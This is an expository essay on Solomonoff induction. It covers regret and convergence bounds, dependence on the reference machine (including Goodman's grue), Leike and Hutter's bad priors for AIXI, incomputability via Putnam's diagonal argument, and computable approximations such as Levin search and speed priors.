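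Published proofs that M converges on all random sequences contained errors. Hutter and Muchnik then constructed a universal prior and a sequence, random for the fair coin, on which the prior's predictions never settle at 1/2. The regret bound still applies, so M's total loss stays within a fixed distance of the coin's in both directions. The agent keeps making wrong predictions, but the resulting gains and losses cancel out. Hutter and Muchnik could not say whether every universal prior fails this way, but they did construct a non-universal predictor that converges on all random sequences.

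Sterkenburg reports that for any two universal priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other. These sequences must be uncomputable, since on a computable sequence both priors converge to the correct next bit. Even on these uncomputable sequences, the two priors' total losses differ by at most a constant, because each prior dominates the other.

### Reliability and optimality

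Sterkenburg distinguishes two senses in which a predictor could be "universal". It is reliable if its probabilities converge to the true ones, with probability 1, in every computable environment. It is optimal if it does about as well as any computable predictor, whatever the environment. Solomonoff's predictor has both properties, the first by his convergence theorem and the second by the regret bound.

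Reliability is useful only if the environment is computable. Hutter considers this a safe assumption because he thinks a non-computable physical system would overturn the Church–Turing thesis. In its usual form, however, that thesis concerns only procedures that a person could follow step by step. The claim that nature is computable is stronger, and Sterkenburg finds it hard to evaluate. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that, as far as he knew, statisticians' computational limits did not apply to nature.

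Even an ordinary coin can have an uncomputable bias. Only countably many numbers are computable, so a bias drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost certainly not one of them, and no hypothesis in the mixture has exactly that bias. Hutter shows that M still predicts well. Laplace's rule is computable, so M's regret against it is bounded by a constant. The expected regret of Laplace's rule against the true coin grows only like ½ log n, which is about 10 bits after a million tosses. M's total error may be infinite in this case, but its average squared error per toss still falls to zero.

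This argument defends M by comparing it with another predictor, so it already relies on the optimality reading. That reading resembles the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. He argued that nobody can guarantee that induction will succeed, but that it will succeed if any method can. The regret bound is a precise version of a similar claim, and it requires no assumption about the world.

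M predicts some uncomputable sequences well. List all programs in order, and let the i-th bit be 1 if the i-th program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. No program can print this whole sequence, but a program that contains n and how many of the first n programs stop can print the first n bits. It runs all n programs side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest must run forever. Specifying the two numbers takes little more than 2 log n bits. For the first million observations, the program's length is therefore less than 60 bits plus a constant that depends on the machine, and M's total loss cannot exceed that length.

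On other sequences, M predicts no better than a coin toss. We can build such a sequence by always choosing as the next bit one to which M gives a probability of at most 1/2, so that M loses at least 1 bit on every step. By the regret bound, any computable predictor must also lose at least n bits over n steps, minus a constant. No computable predictor can therefore do better than M by more than a constant on this sequence, which is all that the optimality reading guarantees.

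Someone with M's exact probabilities could predict every bit of that second sequence. No program can compute those probabilities exactly, so M is not one of the computable predictors that it matches. This weakens the parallel with Reichenbach, whose argument was about methods that people could follow. One could widen the comparison to all predictors that come from lower semicomputable semimeasures, a class that includes M and in which M is still optimal. But that class also includes predictors that nobody could run, and Sterkenburg objects that it hardly looks like a natural description of the prediction methods open to anyone.

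## How much depends on the choice of machine

The regret bound and the convergence theorem both contain a constant that depends on the universal machine. There are infinitely many universal machines, each with its own prior. The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin found independently in the 1960s, limits how far two of these priors can differ.

### The invariance theorem

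Let U and V be universal machines, and suppose that U can run any program for V once it has read a translator of c bits. A program of n bits that prints x on V then becomes a program of n + c bits that prints x on U, so its weight falls by a factor of 2^(−c). This applies to every program for x, and adding them up gives

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) · M_V(x).

Taking negative logarithms shows that an agent using M_U loses at most c bits more than an agent using M_V, on any sequence of any length. A translator in the other direction, which may have a different length, gives a similar limit with the roles reversed.

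Suppose c is 300 bits, which is less than 40 bytes. The probabilities that the two priors assign to the same sequence can then differ by a factor of about 10⁹⁰. The agent with M_U loses 3.32 bits each time it gives the actual bit a probability of 0.1. It could do this on each of the first 90 observations while the agent with M_V predicts every bit correctly and with near certainty. The theorem therefore rules out very little over a short sequence. Over a million observations, however, the extra loss averages at most 0.0003 bits per observation.

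The machine's bias fades because hypotheses that predict badly lose weight. Suppose U gives the hypothesis that a coin is fair 2³⁰⁰ times as much weight as the hypothesis that it lands heads 90% of the time, and the second hypothesis is true. On average, each toss shifts the ratio of their weights by 0.53 bits toward the true hypothesis, so the weights are equal after about 565 tosses. But data don't change the relative weights of two hypotheses that have made the same predictions so far, so the machine alone determines which one the agent prefers.

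### Ten zeros and the colour of emeralds

Suppose the agent has seen ten 0s. On some ordinary machine, suppose the shortest program that prints 0s forever is 10 bits long, and the shortest program that prints ten 0s and then 1s forever is 25 bits long, since it also has to specify when to switch. Both programs fit the observations. If we count only these two, Solomonoff induction makes the next bit 2¹⁵ times as likely to be 0 as 1.

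A "preloaded" machine starts by reading one bit. If the bit is 0, the machine prints ten 0s and then 1s forever. If the bit is 1, it runs the rest of the input as the ordinary machine would. This machine is universal, and its translator for ordinary programs is the single bit 1.

A "flipping" machine runs every program as the ordinary machine would, but reverses each output bit after the tenth. It is universal too, because a program can reverse those bits in advance to cancel the effect.

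| Machine | Endless 0s | Ten 0s, then 1s | Odds after ten 0s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 bits | 25 bits | 32,768 to 1 for a 0 |
| Preloaded | 11 bits | 1 bit | 1,024 to 1 for a 1 |
| Flipping | 25 bits | 10 bits | 32,768 to 1 for a 1 |

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem in 1955 with an invented colour word. An emerald is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two words lead to opposite predictions about the first one examined afterwards. If 0 stands for green and 1 for blue, and the date falls after the tenth emerald, "all emeralds are grue" predicts ten 0s followed by 1s.

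Program length can favour green over grue only after someone has chosen a machine that gives green the shorter program. Green seems simpler because the definition of grue mentions a date, but that definition takes "green" and "blue" as basic words. Someone whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise, would need the date to define green. The flipping machine is in effect a computer built for this person.

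Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, takes Goodman's lesson to be that past data always fit many patterns, and that one can extrapolate only after deciding which patterns to expect to continue. A Bayesian agent makes that decision in its prior.

### Convergence in the limit

Defenders of the universal prior reply that such differences disappear with enough data. If the eleventh bit is a 0, the preloaded machine's special program is ruled out. All its other programs are ordinary programs with one extra bit in front, so from then on the agent makes the same predictions as an agent with the ordinary machine. Its total loss stays 1 bit higher. With the flipping machine, the agent's total loss on endless 0s is at most 25 bits, compared with at most 10 on the ordinary machine.

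Solomonoff's convergence theorem applies to every universal prior, so in a computable environment the predictions of any two of them converge with probability 1. Sterkenburg derives convergence from a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins (1962). Under that theorem, the largest difference between the probabilities that the agent and the true measure give to any future event, however distant, shrinks to zero. Two agents who start with very different machines therefore come to agree about the whole future, not only the next bit.

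This result is strong for machines chosen before the data arrive, but much less useful to someone who has already seen ten 0s and wants to know what comes next. Sterkenburg points out that if we fix two machines and let the sequence grow, the complexities per bit they assign to it converge, but if we fix the sequence first, its complexities on two machines can differ by as much as we like. For any n, some preloaded machine switches after n 0s, and its translator is still only one bit long. Sterkenburg adds that computable approximations to the priors need not converge to each other.

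Rathmanner and Hutter accept that, for any short sequence and any finite continuation, one can choose a machine that predicts that continuation. They propose lengthening the sequence by putting the agent's background knowledge, which could include all of science, in front of it. Alternatively, the agent can treat this knowledge as extra input when measuring the complexity of each hypothesis.

Background knowledge helps against a machine that someone chose without looking at the data. In the emerald case, the record would include grass, leaves and many other things that did not change colour on an arbitrary date. An agent whose machine favoured such changes would already have made many wrong predictions. However, one could still build a machine that encodes a switch at the end of this longer record, again using 1 bit. One needs a reason to prefer some machines to others in order to exclude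 it.

### The search for a natural machine

Rathmanner and Hutter call a machine natural if it does not make intuitively complex strings look simple. They compare an unnatural machine to a computer with a long arbitrary number wired into its hardware. Their suggested formal test is whether the machine has a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. They assume that any two natural machines have short interpreters for each other, so complexities on the two differ only slightly. They admit that using this test to choose the most natural reference machine would be circular, but doubt that the exact choice matters much.

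The test excludes machines with a long string built in, but not the machines in the table. An interpreter for the preloaded machine needs little more than the machine's built-in 25-bit program. An interpreter for the flipping machine needs the number ten and an instruction to reverse bits. Any standard loose enough to accept practical programming languages would accept both machines.

Markus Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to do without a reference machine. He starts with a string of a million random bits, to which a natural computer gives a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A bad computer gives it a probability of more than 1/2, because it prints that string when its input is 0, and otherwise drops the first bit and behaves like the natural computer. The bad computer can imitate the natural one after reading a single bit, but the natural one needs the whole million-bit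 string to imitate the bad one. Müller's idea was that unnatural computers are hard to imitate, so the difficulty of imitating a computer could measure how natural it is.

He therefore defined a random walk over all universal computers. Once a computer has read one bit, it behaves like a new computer, and the walk moves to that one. The bit is random if both choices lead to a universal computer. If only one does, the walk takes that one. If the walk visited each computer with a stable long-run frequency, these frequencies would measure how natural each computer is, without anyone having to choose a starting point.

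Müller proved that the walk between computers does not settle into stable frequencies. He constructed an endless chain of universal computers in which each leads to the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so a walk that enters the chain may never leave it. He compares the chain to a computer virus because each computer in it mostly emulates slightly altered copies of itself. Some smaller sets of computers do have stable frequencies, but using them requires choosing a set.

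Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. If all the outputs of a set of computers are renamed by one computable rule, such as reversing every bit after the tenth, the renamed computers imitate one another exactly as the originals did. A method based only on imitation therefore gives no grounds for preferring one set to the other. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will face this ambiguity. He proves this only for his own method, but the argument seems hard to escape without some appeal to what the symbols stand for.

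Another approach is to use a very small language. Lambda calculus has only variables, function definitions and function applications. John Tromp's binary lambda calculus writes these as bits, and an interpreter for the language, written in the language itself, takes fewer than 300 bits. A definition this short has no room for a million random bits, which rules out Müller's bad computer, but 20 or 30 bits are enough to build in a preference for switching after ten 0s. There are other very small languages, and ranking them by size requires a language in which to describe them.

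Solomonoff long regarded the dependence on the machine as a serious flaw and looked for an objective choice. Sterkenburg reports that Solomonoff later accepted the choice as a subjective part of the agent's prior information. Rudolf Carnap, the philosopher whose inductive logic had inspired Solomonoff's work, had made a similar change. In 1950 he proposed a single measure of how strongly evidence supports a prediction, but by 1952 he had replaced it with a continuum of measures from which the user had to choose. Solomonoff's later position is close to that of the subjective Bayesians, because choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing the weights of a Bayesian mixture.

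### Does the prior support Occam's razor?

Rathmanner and Hutter regard Occam's preference for simpler hypotheses as common sense. When a watch shows one o'clock, people reasonably believe that it is one o'clock, although the watch could be two hours slow or a friend could have set it forward as a joke. They argue that the universal prior makes this preference precise. The prior also follows Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that agrees with the observations, since its sum includes every program that fits them.

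Rathmanner and Hutter also use Occam's razor to answer the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible data sets. They consider it absurd to treat all data sets as equally likely in a world so full of structure. They say one can prove that learning works if one assumes a bias towards structured environments and prefers simple theories.

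Sterkenburg spells out an argument for Occam's razor that he finds suggested in many writings on the subject. Solomonoff's predictors assign higher probability to continuations that make the whole sequence more compressible, and in that sense simpler. They also converge to the truth in every computable environment. The argument's conclusion is that predictors biased toward simplicity are reliable.

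Sterkenburg objects that convergence comes from dominance. Solomonoff's predictors are Bayesian mixtures over all lower semicomputable hypotheses, and any mixture over a countable list converges to the truth if the truth is on the list. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the lengths of the programs, and it shows only that an agent that assumes its environment is lower semicomputable will do well if that assumption is true.

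Suppose a hypothesis with a 10-bit description and one with a 1,000-bit description swap weights. The new mixture gives more weight to the more complex of the two, but it still dominates every hypothesis on the list and converges in all the same environments. However, the bound on its regret relative to the simpler hypothesis rises from about 10 bits to about 1,000.

In his later chapter, Sterkenburg adds that the link with simplicity depends on choosing one of many ways to write the prior, since the programs could equally be generated with a biased coin. He also notes that any probability distribution corresponds to some scheme for describing sequences that gives more probable sequences shorter descriptions, so every predictor prefers simplicity by the standards of its own scheme.

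Some preference for simplicity is unavoidable, since almost all of the infinitely many programs must have very small weights. But this is equally true on the flipping machine, and it does not make green simpler than grue.

The agent does learn faster if the real environment has a shorter program on the chosen machine. Rathmanner and Hutter think the world is clearly highly structured, but they know this from experience, and generalising from experience is what Occam's razor was supposed to justify. They make a good case that the prior formalises the razor for a chosen machine, but a much weaker case that it supports the razor.

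### Prediction and action

An agent that only predicts loses at most c extra bits over its whole life by using a badly chosen machine instead of a better one. Its beliefs don't affect which observations it receives, so a false hypothesis cannot keep making different predictions from the true one without losing weight. An agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never test a false belief about actions it doesn't take.

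Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) how much the choice of machine matters for AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. Suppose a left button gives a reward of 0.5 and a right button gives 1, but the universal machine puts 99% of the prior weight on a false hypothesis, in which the left button gives 0.5 and a single press of the right button ends all rewards forever. AIXI then expects at most 0.01 per turn from pressing the right button and at least 0.495 from always pressing the left, so it presses the left.

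The agent receives a reward of 0.5, as the false hypothesis predicted, so that hypothesis loses no weight. The same thing happens on every later turn. The agent predicts its rewards almost perfectly and still earns only half of what it could. More data of this kind will never correct the mistake, because the true and false hypotheses differ only in what they predict about a button that the agent does not press.

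Leike and Hutter's construction works for any computable policy, or rule for choosing actions. The prior puts most of its weight on environments that behave normally while the agent follows the policy and give no reward once the agent departs from it. All other environments keep some weight, so the prior is still universal. AIXI follows the policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a threshold, which the machine's designer can make as low as desired. For example, if the policy is to do nothing, AIXI may do nothing forever.

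The result also undermines the claim that AIXI is the best possible agent. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Rathmanner and Hutter call AIXI the most intelligent agent possible by this definition. But the weights depend on the choice of universal machine, and the agent that always presses the left button gets the top score when the weights are based on its own machine.

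Pareto optimality is a weaker standard, which requires that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, including doing nothing, meets this standard in the class of all computable environments.

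## Why the prior and its predictions cannot be computed

M(x) is an infinite sum over programs, and some programs run forever without ever printing x. A computer can still approach the sum from below, with estimates that never decrease. At stage t, the estimate is the total weight of the minimal inputs of up to t bits that print x within t steps.

On the toy machine, suppose that reading a bit and printing a bit each take one step. The estimate of M(0) is 1/2 at stage 2, when the machine has read the input 0 and printed its first bit. The estimate rises to 3/4 at stage 3, 7/8 at stage 4 and 15/16 at stage 5, and then stays there. Anyone who knows the machine's four rules can see that it will not rise further. On a universal machine, the estimate of M(x) might stay the same for a billion stages and then rise because a slow program prints x.

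No program can compute how far the estimate still has to rise. If one could, we could use it to tell whether a 50-bit input will ever print x. We would wait until the estimate was less than 2⁻⁵⁰ below M(x). If the input had not printed x by then, it never would, because adding its weight of 2⁻⁵⁰ would push the estimate above M(x). The same method would work for inputs of any length. Some inputs run another program and print x only if that program stops, so the method would also tell us which programs stop. This is the halting problem, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case.

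For the same reason, no program can calculate how many stages are enough for a given accuracy. The number of stages needed for n correct bits grows faster than any computable function of n.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam published a more general argument in 1963, a year before Solomonoff's papers appeared. He was arguing against Carnap's inductive logic, which tried to define how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Sterkenburg explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam set two conditions for such a definition. First, if the observations follow a computable pattern, the probability that the pattern will hold next time must eventually rise above 0.5 and stay there. Second, it must be possible to compute how many more confirming observations would bring the probability above 0.5. Later versions of the argument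 replace the second condition with the slightly stronger condition that the predictor is computable.

No predictor can meet both conditions. Given any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence one bit at a time, using the bits chosen so far as the predictor's observations. On each turn, the program chooses 0 if the predictor gives a 1 a probability above 0.5, and chooses 1 otherwise. The resulting "diagonal" sequence is computable because a program generates it, but the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above 0.5, so it never learns the pattern.

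A program may be able to compute the predictor's probabilities only approximately, in which case it cannot always determine whether one is above 0.5. This makes little difference, because if the program computes each probability to within 0.01 and always outputs the bit with the lower estimated probability, the predictor never assigns the actual bit a probability above 0.51.

Laplace's rule shows how simple the diagonal sequence can be. The rule first gives a 1 a probability of 1/2, so the first bit is a 1. It then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so the second bit is a 0. The probability returns to 1/2, the third bit is a 1, and the sequence continues 101010…. This pattern is easy to continue, but Laplace's rule counts the 1s and ignores their order, so it never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2.

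A more sophisticated predictor usually has a more complicated diagonal sequence, but a program can print that sequence using only the predictor's program and a few extra instructions. The predictor loses at least 1 bit every turn, while an agent that guessed the right program would lose nothing.

Therefore, no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Solomonoff induction learns them all, by the convergence theorem, so its predictions cannot be computable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, derive the same contradiction from dominance. If M were computable, some program would print the diagonal sequence against M. Suppose this sequence has weight 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ in the prior. M must then give every beginning of the sequence a probability of at least 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. But M gives each bit a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the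 first 501 bits a probability of at most 2⁻⁵⁰¹.

Carnap doubted that a predictor needs to learn every computable pattern. Putnam's example was a law that objects at prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously. He wanted to consider only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of the observations just before it. Putnam insisted that scientists' existing methods could establish the law about primes, so any adequate account of those methods had to allow for it.

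Putnam also thought that scientists could avoid the problem with a different method, in which they propose hypotheses over time and always use the earliest proposed one that fits all the data. If someone proposes the true hypothesis, the scientists will eventually adopt it and never abandon it. Sterkenburg, building on work by the philosopher Kevin Kelly and colleagues, objects that this depends on where the hypotheses come from. No program can list all and only the computable sequences, so any computable source of hypotheses will miss some. A Bayesian agent could also use an uncomputable outside source. Putnam's result therefore limits every method of prediction, not only Carnap's.

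### Why predictions are harder than the prior

M's probability that the next bit after x is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x). A program can approach both numbers from below, but the ratio of its estimates can rise or fall as they increase. The table shows this for the probability of a 1 after a 0 on the toy machine.

| Stage | Estimate of M(0) | Estimate of M(01) | Estimated probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
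| 3 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 7/8 | 1/4 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 15/16 | 1/4 | 0.267 |
| 7 | 15/16 | 9/32 | 0.300 |

The probability rises at stage 4, when the alternating program prints its second bit. It falls at stage 5 because the copying program has printed 0 but not yet 01. It reaches the correct value at stage 7.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no procedure can approach the predictions from below. Suppose one could, and apply it to sequences of only 1s. An endless run of 1s is computable, so M must eventually give another 1 a probability above 0.5. The procedure's estimates never exceed M's probability, so once an estimate passes 0.5, M's probability must be above 0.5 too. A program can search runs of every length in parallel until it finds one for which the estimate passes 0.5.

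The program prints that run of 1s followed by a 0. It then looks for a further run of 1s after which M again gives another 1 a probability above 0.5. It must find one, because a sequence that ends in 1s forever is also computable. It prints this run and another 0, and continues in the same way. The resulting sequence is computable, yet M gives the wrong bit the higher probability infinitely often, which contradicts the convergence theorem. This construction does not work with estimates that can fall, because an estimate above 0.5 might later drop below it.

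Leike and Hutter had proved the same result using a sequence in which every second bit copies the one before, but M's probability for the copies does not converge to 1. If M's predictions could be approximated from below, some lower semicomputable hypothesis would predict the copies with certainty and the other bits as M does. M would dominate this hypothesis, so M's probability for the copies would have to converge to 1, which contradicts how the sequence was chosen.

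Leike and Hutter also place several versions of the prior in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how far they are from being computable. For example, if M(x) is greater than 0.1, a program will eventually find a stage at which the estimate passes 0.1. Otherwise, the program may search forever. This puts M on the lowest uncomputable level. The table gives results for three versions.

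| Version | Probability of a sequence | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| M | Lower semicomputable | Limit-computable |
| M with Solomonoff's normalisation | Limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| M without the programs that stall | Not limit-computable on some machines | Not limit-computable on some machines |

None of the limit-computable entries can be approximated from below alone or from above alone. Leike and Hutter compare limit-computable functions to "anytime" algorithms, which a user can stop at any moment to get a preliminary answer. The answer is close to correct if the algorithm has run long enough, but the user does not know how long that is. They argue that a theoretical ideal is useless unless it is at least limit-computable, because ordinary computers cannot approximate anything higher in the hierarchy.

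The last row fails this test. On the toy machine, it is easy to remove the one program that stalls. On a universal machine, a program belongs in the sum only if its output eventually reaches every length, and no finite number of stages can confirm this. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine for which no computable sequence of estimates converges to the resulting probabilities, even if the estimates may both rise and fall.

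### Stronger machines

A computer with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program will stop, could find M(x) to any accuracy. It would write a program that searches for a stage at which the estimate of M(x) exceeds 1/2 and stops if it finds one, then use the oracle to check whether that program stops. Each such check halves the range in which M(x) can lie, so 20 checks narrow it to a width of less than a millionth.

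A computer with the oracle could print the diagonal sequence against M, and so predict every bit of it. Solomonoff induction is therefore not optimal among predictors that can use the oracle.

Putnam's argument also applies if one averages instead over hypotheses that use the oracle. For any predictor that is computable with the oracle, one can build a sequence that is also computable with the oracle and that the predictor never learns. The same is true if one adds a second oracle that answers questions about programs using the first. Sterkenburg adds that his own proof can be repeated in the same way for predictions that a program with an oracle could approach from below. The class of predictors at each level of this hierarchy therefore contains no universal predictor.

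This does not make M incoherent. Ord and Kieu point out in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* that a diagonal argument produces a contradiction only if we assume that machines of some type can compute their own diagonal function. A more powerful type of machine can compute that function without contradiction.

### Is the incomputability benign?

Solomonoff considered the incomputability benign because one can keep improving an approximation indefinitely. In 1997 he wrote that algorithmic probability could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for systems that learn from data. Sterkenburg compares this to ideal epistemology, where philosophers study standards of rationality that no person could meet but that people can still try to approach.

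Putnam's argument gives Solomonoff some support. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka observed in 1965 that an optimal strategy for induction, if there is one, cannot be computable. Any method that learns every computable pattern must be incomputable, so it is unfair to criticize M in particular for being incomputable.

However, someone who accepts an uncomputable ideal could choose a simpler one than M. A mixture over all computable measures also converges in every computable environment, and it loses no probability to programs that stall. Sterkenburg asks why anyone who has given up computability would not prefer this mixture. A defender of M could answer that a program can at least approximate M from below, but that defence depends on what such approximations can do.

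An agent has to state its prediction before the next observation arrives, so it must stop the computation and use the current estimate. Sterkenburg argues that this undermines the appeal to approximation. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the rule and the approximation together form a computable predictor, which cannot be universal. Otherwise, the agent relies on something no computer can do, so the approximation does not make M usable in practice.

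Suppose the agent runs the approximation for 2ⁿ steps before making its n-th prediction. Another program can simulate those steps and print whichever bit the agent considers less likely, so the agent never gives the actual next bit a probability above 0.5. M's probability for these bits approaches 1, so the approximation's error eventually stays close to 0.5 or above it. A stricter rule, such as waiting until the estimate has changed by less than 0.01 over a billion steps, fails on another sequence constructed in the same way. Each prediction would get close to M's if the agent waited long enough, but no program can calculate how long that is for every sequence.

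This objection seems correct, but its practical importance depends on the environment. If a predictor learns every sequence that programs can print within some time limit, its diagonal sequence must take longer than that to print. An agent whose observations come from faster programs will never encounter that sequence, and practical versions of Solomonoff induction can rely on such limits. But the agent then has to assume something about how much computation its environment uses, an assumption that is not part of the original theory.

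Solomonoff induction also gives little guidance on which approximation to choose. Sterkenburg notes that for any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine and a set of limits under which that predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out no computable predictor until someone chooses a machine. Sterkenburg also reports that computable approximations to different universal priors need not converge, so defenders of the ideal cannot rely on convergence to answer the worry about the choice of machine while relying on approximation to answer the worry about incomputability.

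## Approximations that limit program length and running time

The most direct way to make Solomonoff induction computable is to consider only programs of at most l bits and run each for at most t steps. The agent drops programs whose output disagrees with the observations. It then compares the total weight of the remaining programs that predict each possible next bit, as before.

Every program of at most l bits is the beginning of some input of exactly l bits. There are 2^l such inputs, so running each for at most t steps takes up to t · 2^l steps per prediction. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter (2002) gives a running time of the same order for a version of AIXI that he describes as superior to any other agent with time limit t and space limit l.

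For l = 40 bits, there are about 1.1 trillion inputs. If each runs for a million steps, a computer that executes a billion steps per second would take about 35 years to make one prediction. A million such computers would take 18 minutes, but each additional bit doubles the time, so at 60 bits the same million computers would take 37 years. Forty bits is only enough to store about five letters of ordinary text, and even the interpreter for binary lambda calculus is more than 200 bits long.

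Random environments cause a further problem, because a program that prints the results of 100 particular coin tosses usually needs about 100 bits. Long before the hundredth toss, an agent limited to programs of at most 40 bits will probably have none left that match its observations, and its prediction becomes 0 divided by 0. The agent can avoid this by using programs that compute probabilities instead of printing bits, since a short program of this kind can represent a fair coin for any number of tosses. The time limit must also apply to each prediction separately, because a program with only t steps in total runs out of them once the sequence is long enough.

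The regret bound still holds when the agent considers only programs that have at most l bits and answer within t steps. The agent loses at most l bits more than any of these programs, but it has no such guarantee against a predictor that exceeds either limit. Its own calculation takes about t · 2^l steps, so none of its hypotheses can simulate a world that contains the agent.

### Levin's search

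The direct method allows a 40-bit program as much time as a 10-bit one. Levin's search instead gives an n-bit program 2^(−n) of the total running time. Levin designed it for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. The search runs all programs side by side and stops when one produces a correct answer.

If some n-bit program solves the problem, the search takes at most 2^n times as long as that program needs to find and check the answer, even if nobody knows in advance which program it is. For example, if a 20-bit program needs 1,000 steps, the search takes at most about a billion steps.

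One version numbers the programs and runs them in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 and so on, so that the first gets every second step and the second gets every fourth. Another version works in phases. In phase i, it runs each program p of at most i bits for 2^(i − length(p)) steps, then starts again with twice the time. Hutter points out that the first version is at most a constant factor slower than the second, because the second is one of the programs on the list.

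An agent could use the search to find a program that prints the observations so far, since that is easy to check. The version with phases finds a program for which

length(p) + log t(p)

is close to the minimum, where t(p) is the running time. Doubling the running time thus costs as much as adding one bit to the program. But the search stops at a single program, and an agent that relied on it would ignore every other explanation of the data.

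The factor of 2^n is also large. Hutter describes an algorithm that reduces it to 5 by running only programs that provably compute the required function within a provable time. But searching for the proofs adds a constant that grows exponentially with proof length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, his bound on this constant exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps. The algorithm cannot compute M itself, because no program computes M.

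### Speed priors

In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) objected that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His alternative keeps programs of every length but gives slow ones less weight. Its postulate, as *The New AI* states it, is that the total prior probability of everything that takes more than t steps to compute is at most inversely proportional to t.

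The definition uses the phases of Levin's search:

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−i) · (total weight of the programs that print x in phase i),

where the sum runs over all phases i and a program of n bits has weight 2^(−n). A program of n bits that takes t steps first succeeds in a phase close to n + log t. It therefore contributes about 2^(−n)/t from the phase number and another factor of 2^(−n) from its own weight. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that S_Fast(x) equals the sum of 2^(−2n)/t over all programs for x, up to a constant factor. They propose a second prior, S_Kt, which counts the length only once and gives each program the weight 2^(−n)/t.

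Suppose two programs fit the observations. One has 20 bits and takes 2⁴⁵ steps, and the other has 50 bits and takes 2¹⁰ steps.

| Prior | Weight of the short, slow program | Weight of the long, fast program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰ | Favours the short one by 2³⁰ |
| S_Fast | 2⁻⁸⁵ | 2⁻¹¹⁰ | Favours the short one by 2²⁵ |
| S_Kt | 2⁻⁶⁵ | 2⁻⁶⁰ | Favours the fast one by 2⁵ |

Schmidhuber's prior favours the slow program here, despite its name, because the other program's extra length counts twice.

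Both priors satisfy the postulate. The proof for S_Kt is short. If no program can print a sequence within t steps, every program of length n that prints it contributes less than 2^(−n)/t to its probability. By Kraft's inequality, the factors 2^(−n) add up to at most 1 over all the sequences that first exceed the time limit, so the total probability of these sequences is at most 1/t. An agent with this prior initially assigns a probability of at most one in a million to observing anything that takes over a million steps to compute. As the sequence grows, the agent has to accept longer running times, because even the fastest program needs time to print each bit.

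The time penalty adds little to the agent's loss when the environment is easy to compute. If a 100-bit program prints the first n observations in n² steps, S_Kt gives them a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰/n². The total loss is then at most 100 + 2 log n bits, or about 140 bits after a million observations, compared with at most 100 for M. If the program needs 2^n steps, the limit is 100 + n bits, which is more than the n bits the agent would lose by giving each binary observation probability 1/2. With S_Kt, the agent no longer has the guarantee that it will learn every computable environment.

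Filan and colleagues prove a general result for environments whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning within some fixed power of n steps. The estimate only has to be correct up to a constant factor. If an agent that knows the environment has an expected total loss of L, an agent that uses S_Kt loses at most

2D + 2√(L · D)

more, where D grows no faster than log n. Each step's loss here lies between 0 and 1. If the environment is deterministic and correct predictions cost nothing, L is zero, and the number of errors grows at most in proportion to log n.

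Filan and colleagues prove a similar limit for S_Fast only in deterministic environments. The difficulty in random environments is that S_Fast penalizes length twice. A program that reproduces a series of coin tosses contains the results in its text, so S_Fast counts the random bits twice. The lower bound on the probability of n tosses falls from about 2^(−n) to about 2^(−2n), and the resulting limit on the regret is about n bits, which is useless. They suspect that the stronger result is false for S_Fast but leave the question open.

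The running times favour S_Fast.

| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approximate it on any sequence of n bits | Exponential in n | Doubly exponential in n |
| The same, if a program prints the sequence in polynomial time | Polynomial | Exponential |
| Random environments with a proven loss bound | None in general | All that a program can estimate in polynomial time |

To approximate either prior, Filan and colleagues run the phases until the uncounted programs can add only a small share of the total. Running k phases takes 2^(k+1) · (k − 1) + 2 steps. With S_Fast, about 2n phases are enough for n observations, ignoring smaller terms. For 40 observations, this is about 2 × 10²⁶ steps in the worst case.

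S_Kt takes much longer because long programs can add up to a significant share of the total weight. As many as 2^(k+1) programs of k + 1 bits may be fast enough to have a weight of 2^(−k−1)/(k + 1) each, so together they can contribute up to 1/(k + 1). This bound falls so slowly as k increases that the number of phases has to grow roughly like 2^n for n observations. For ten observations, the method may need more than a thousand phases and 10³⁰⁰ steps.

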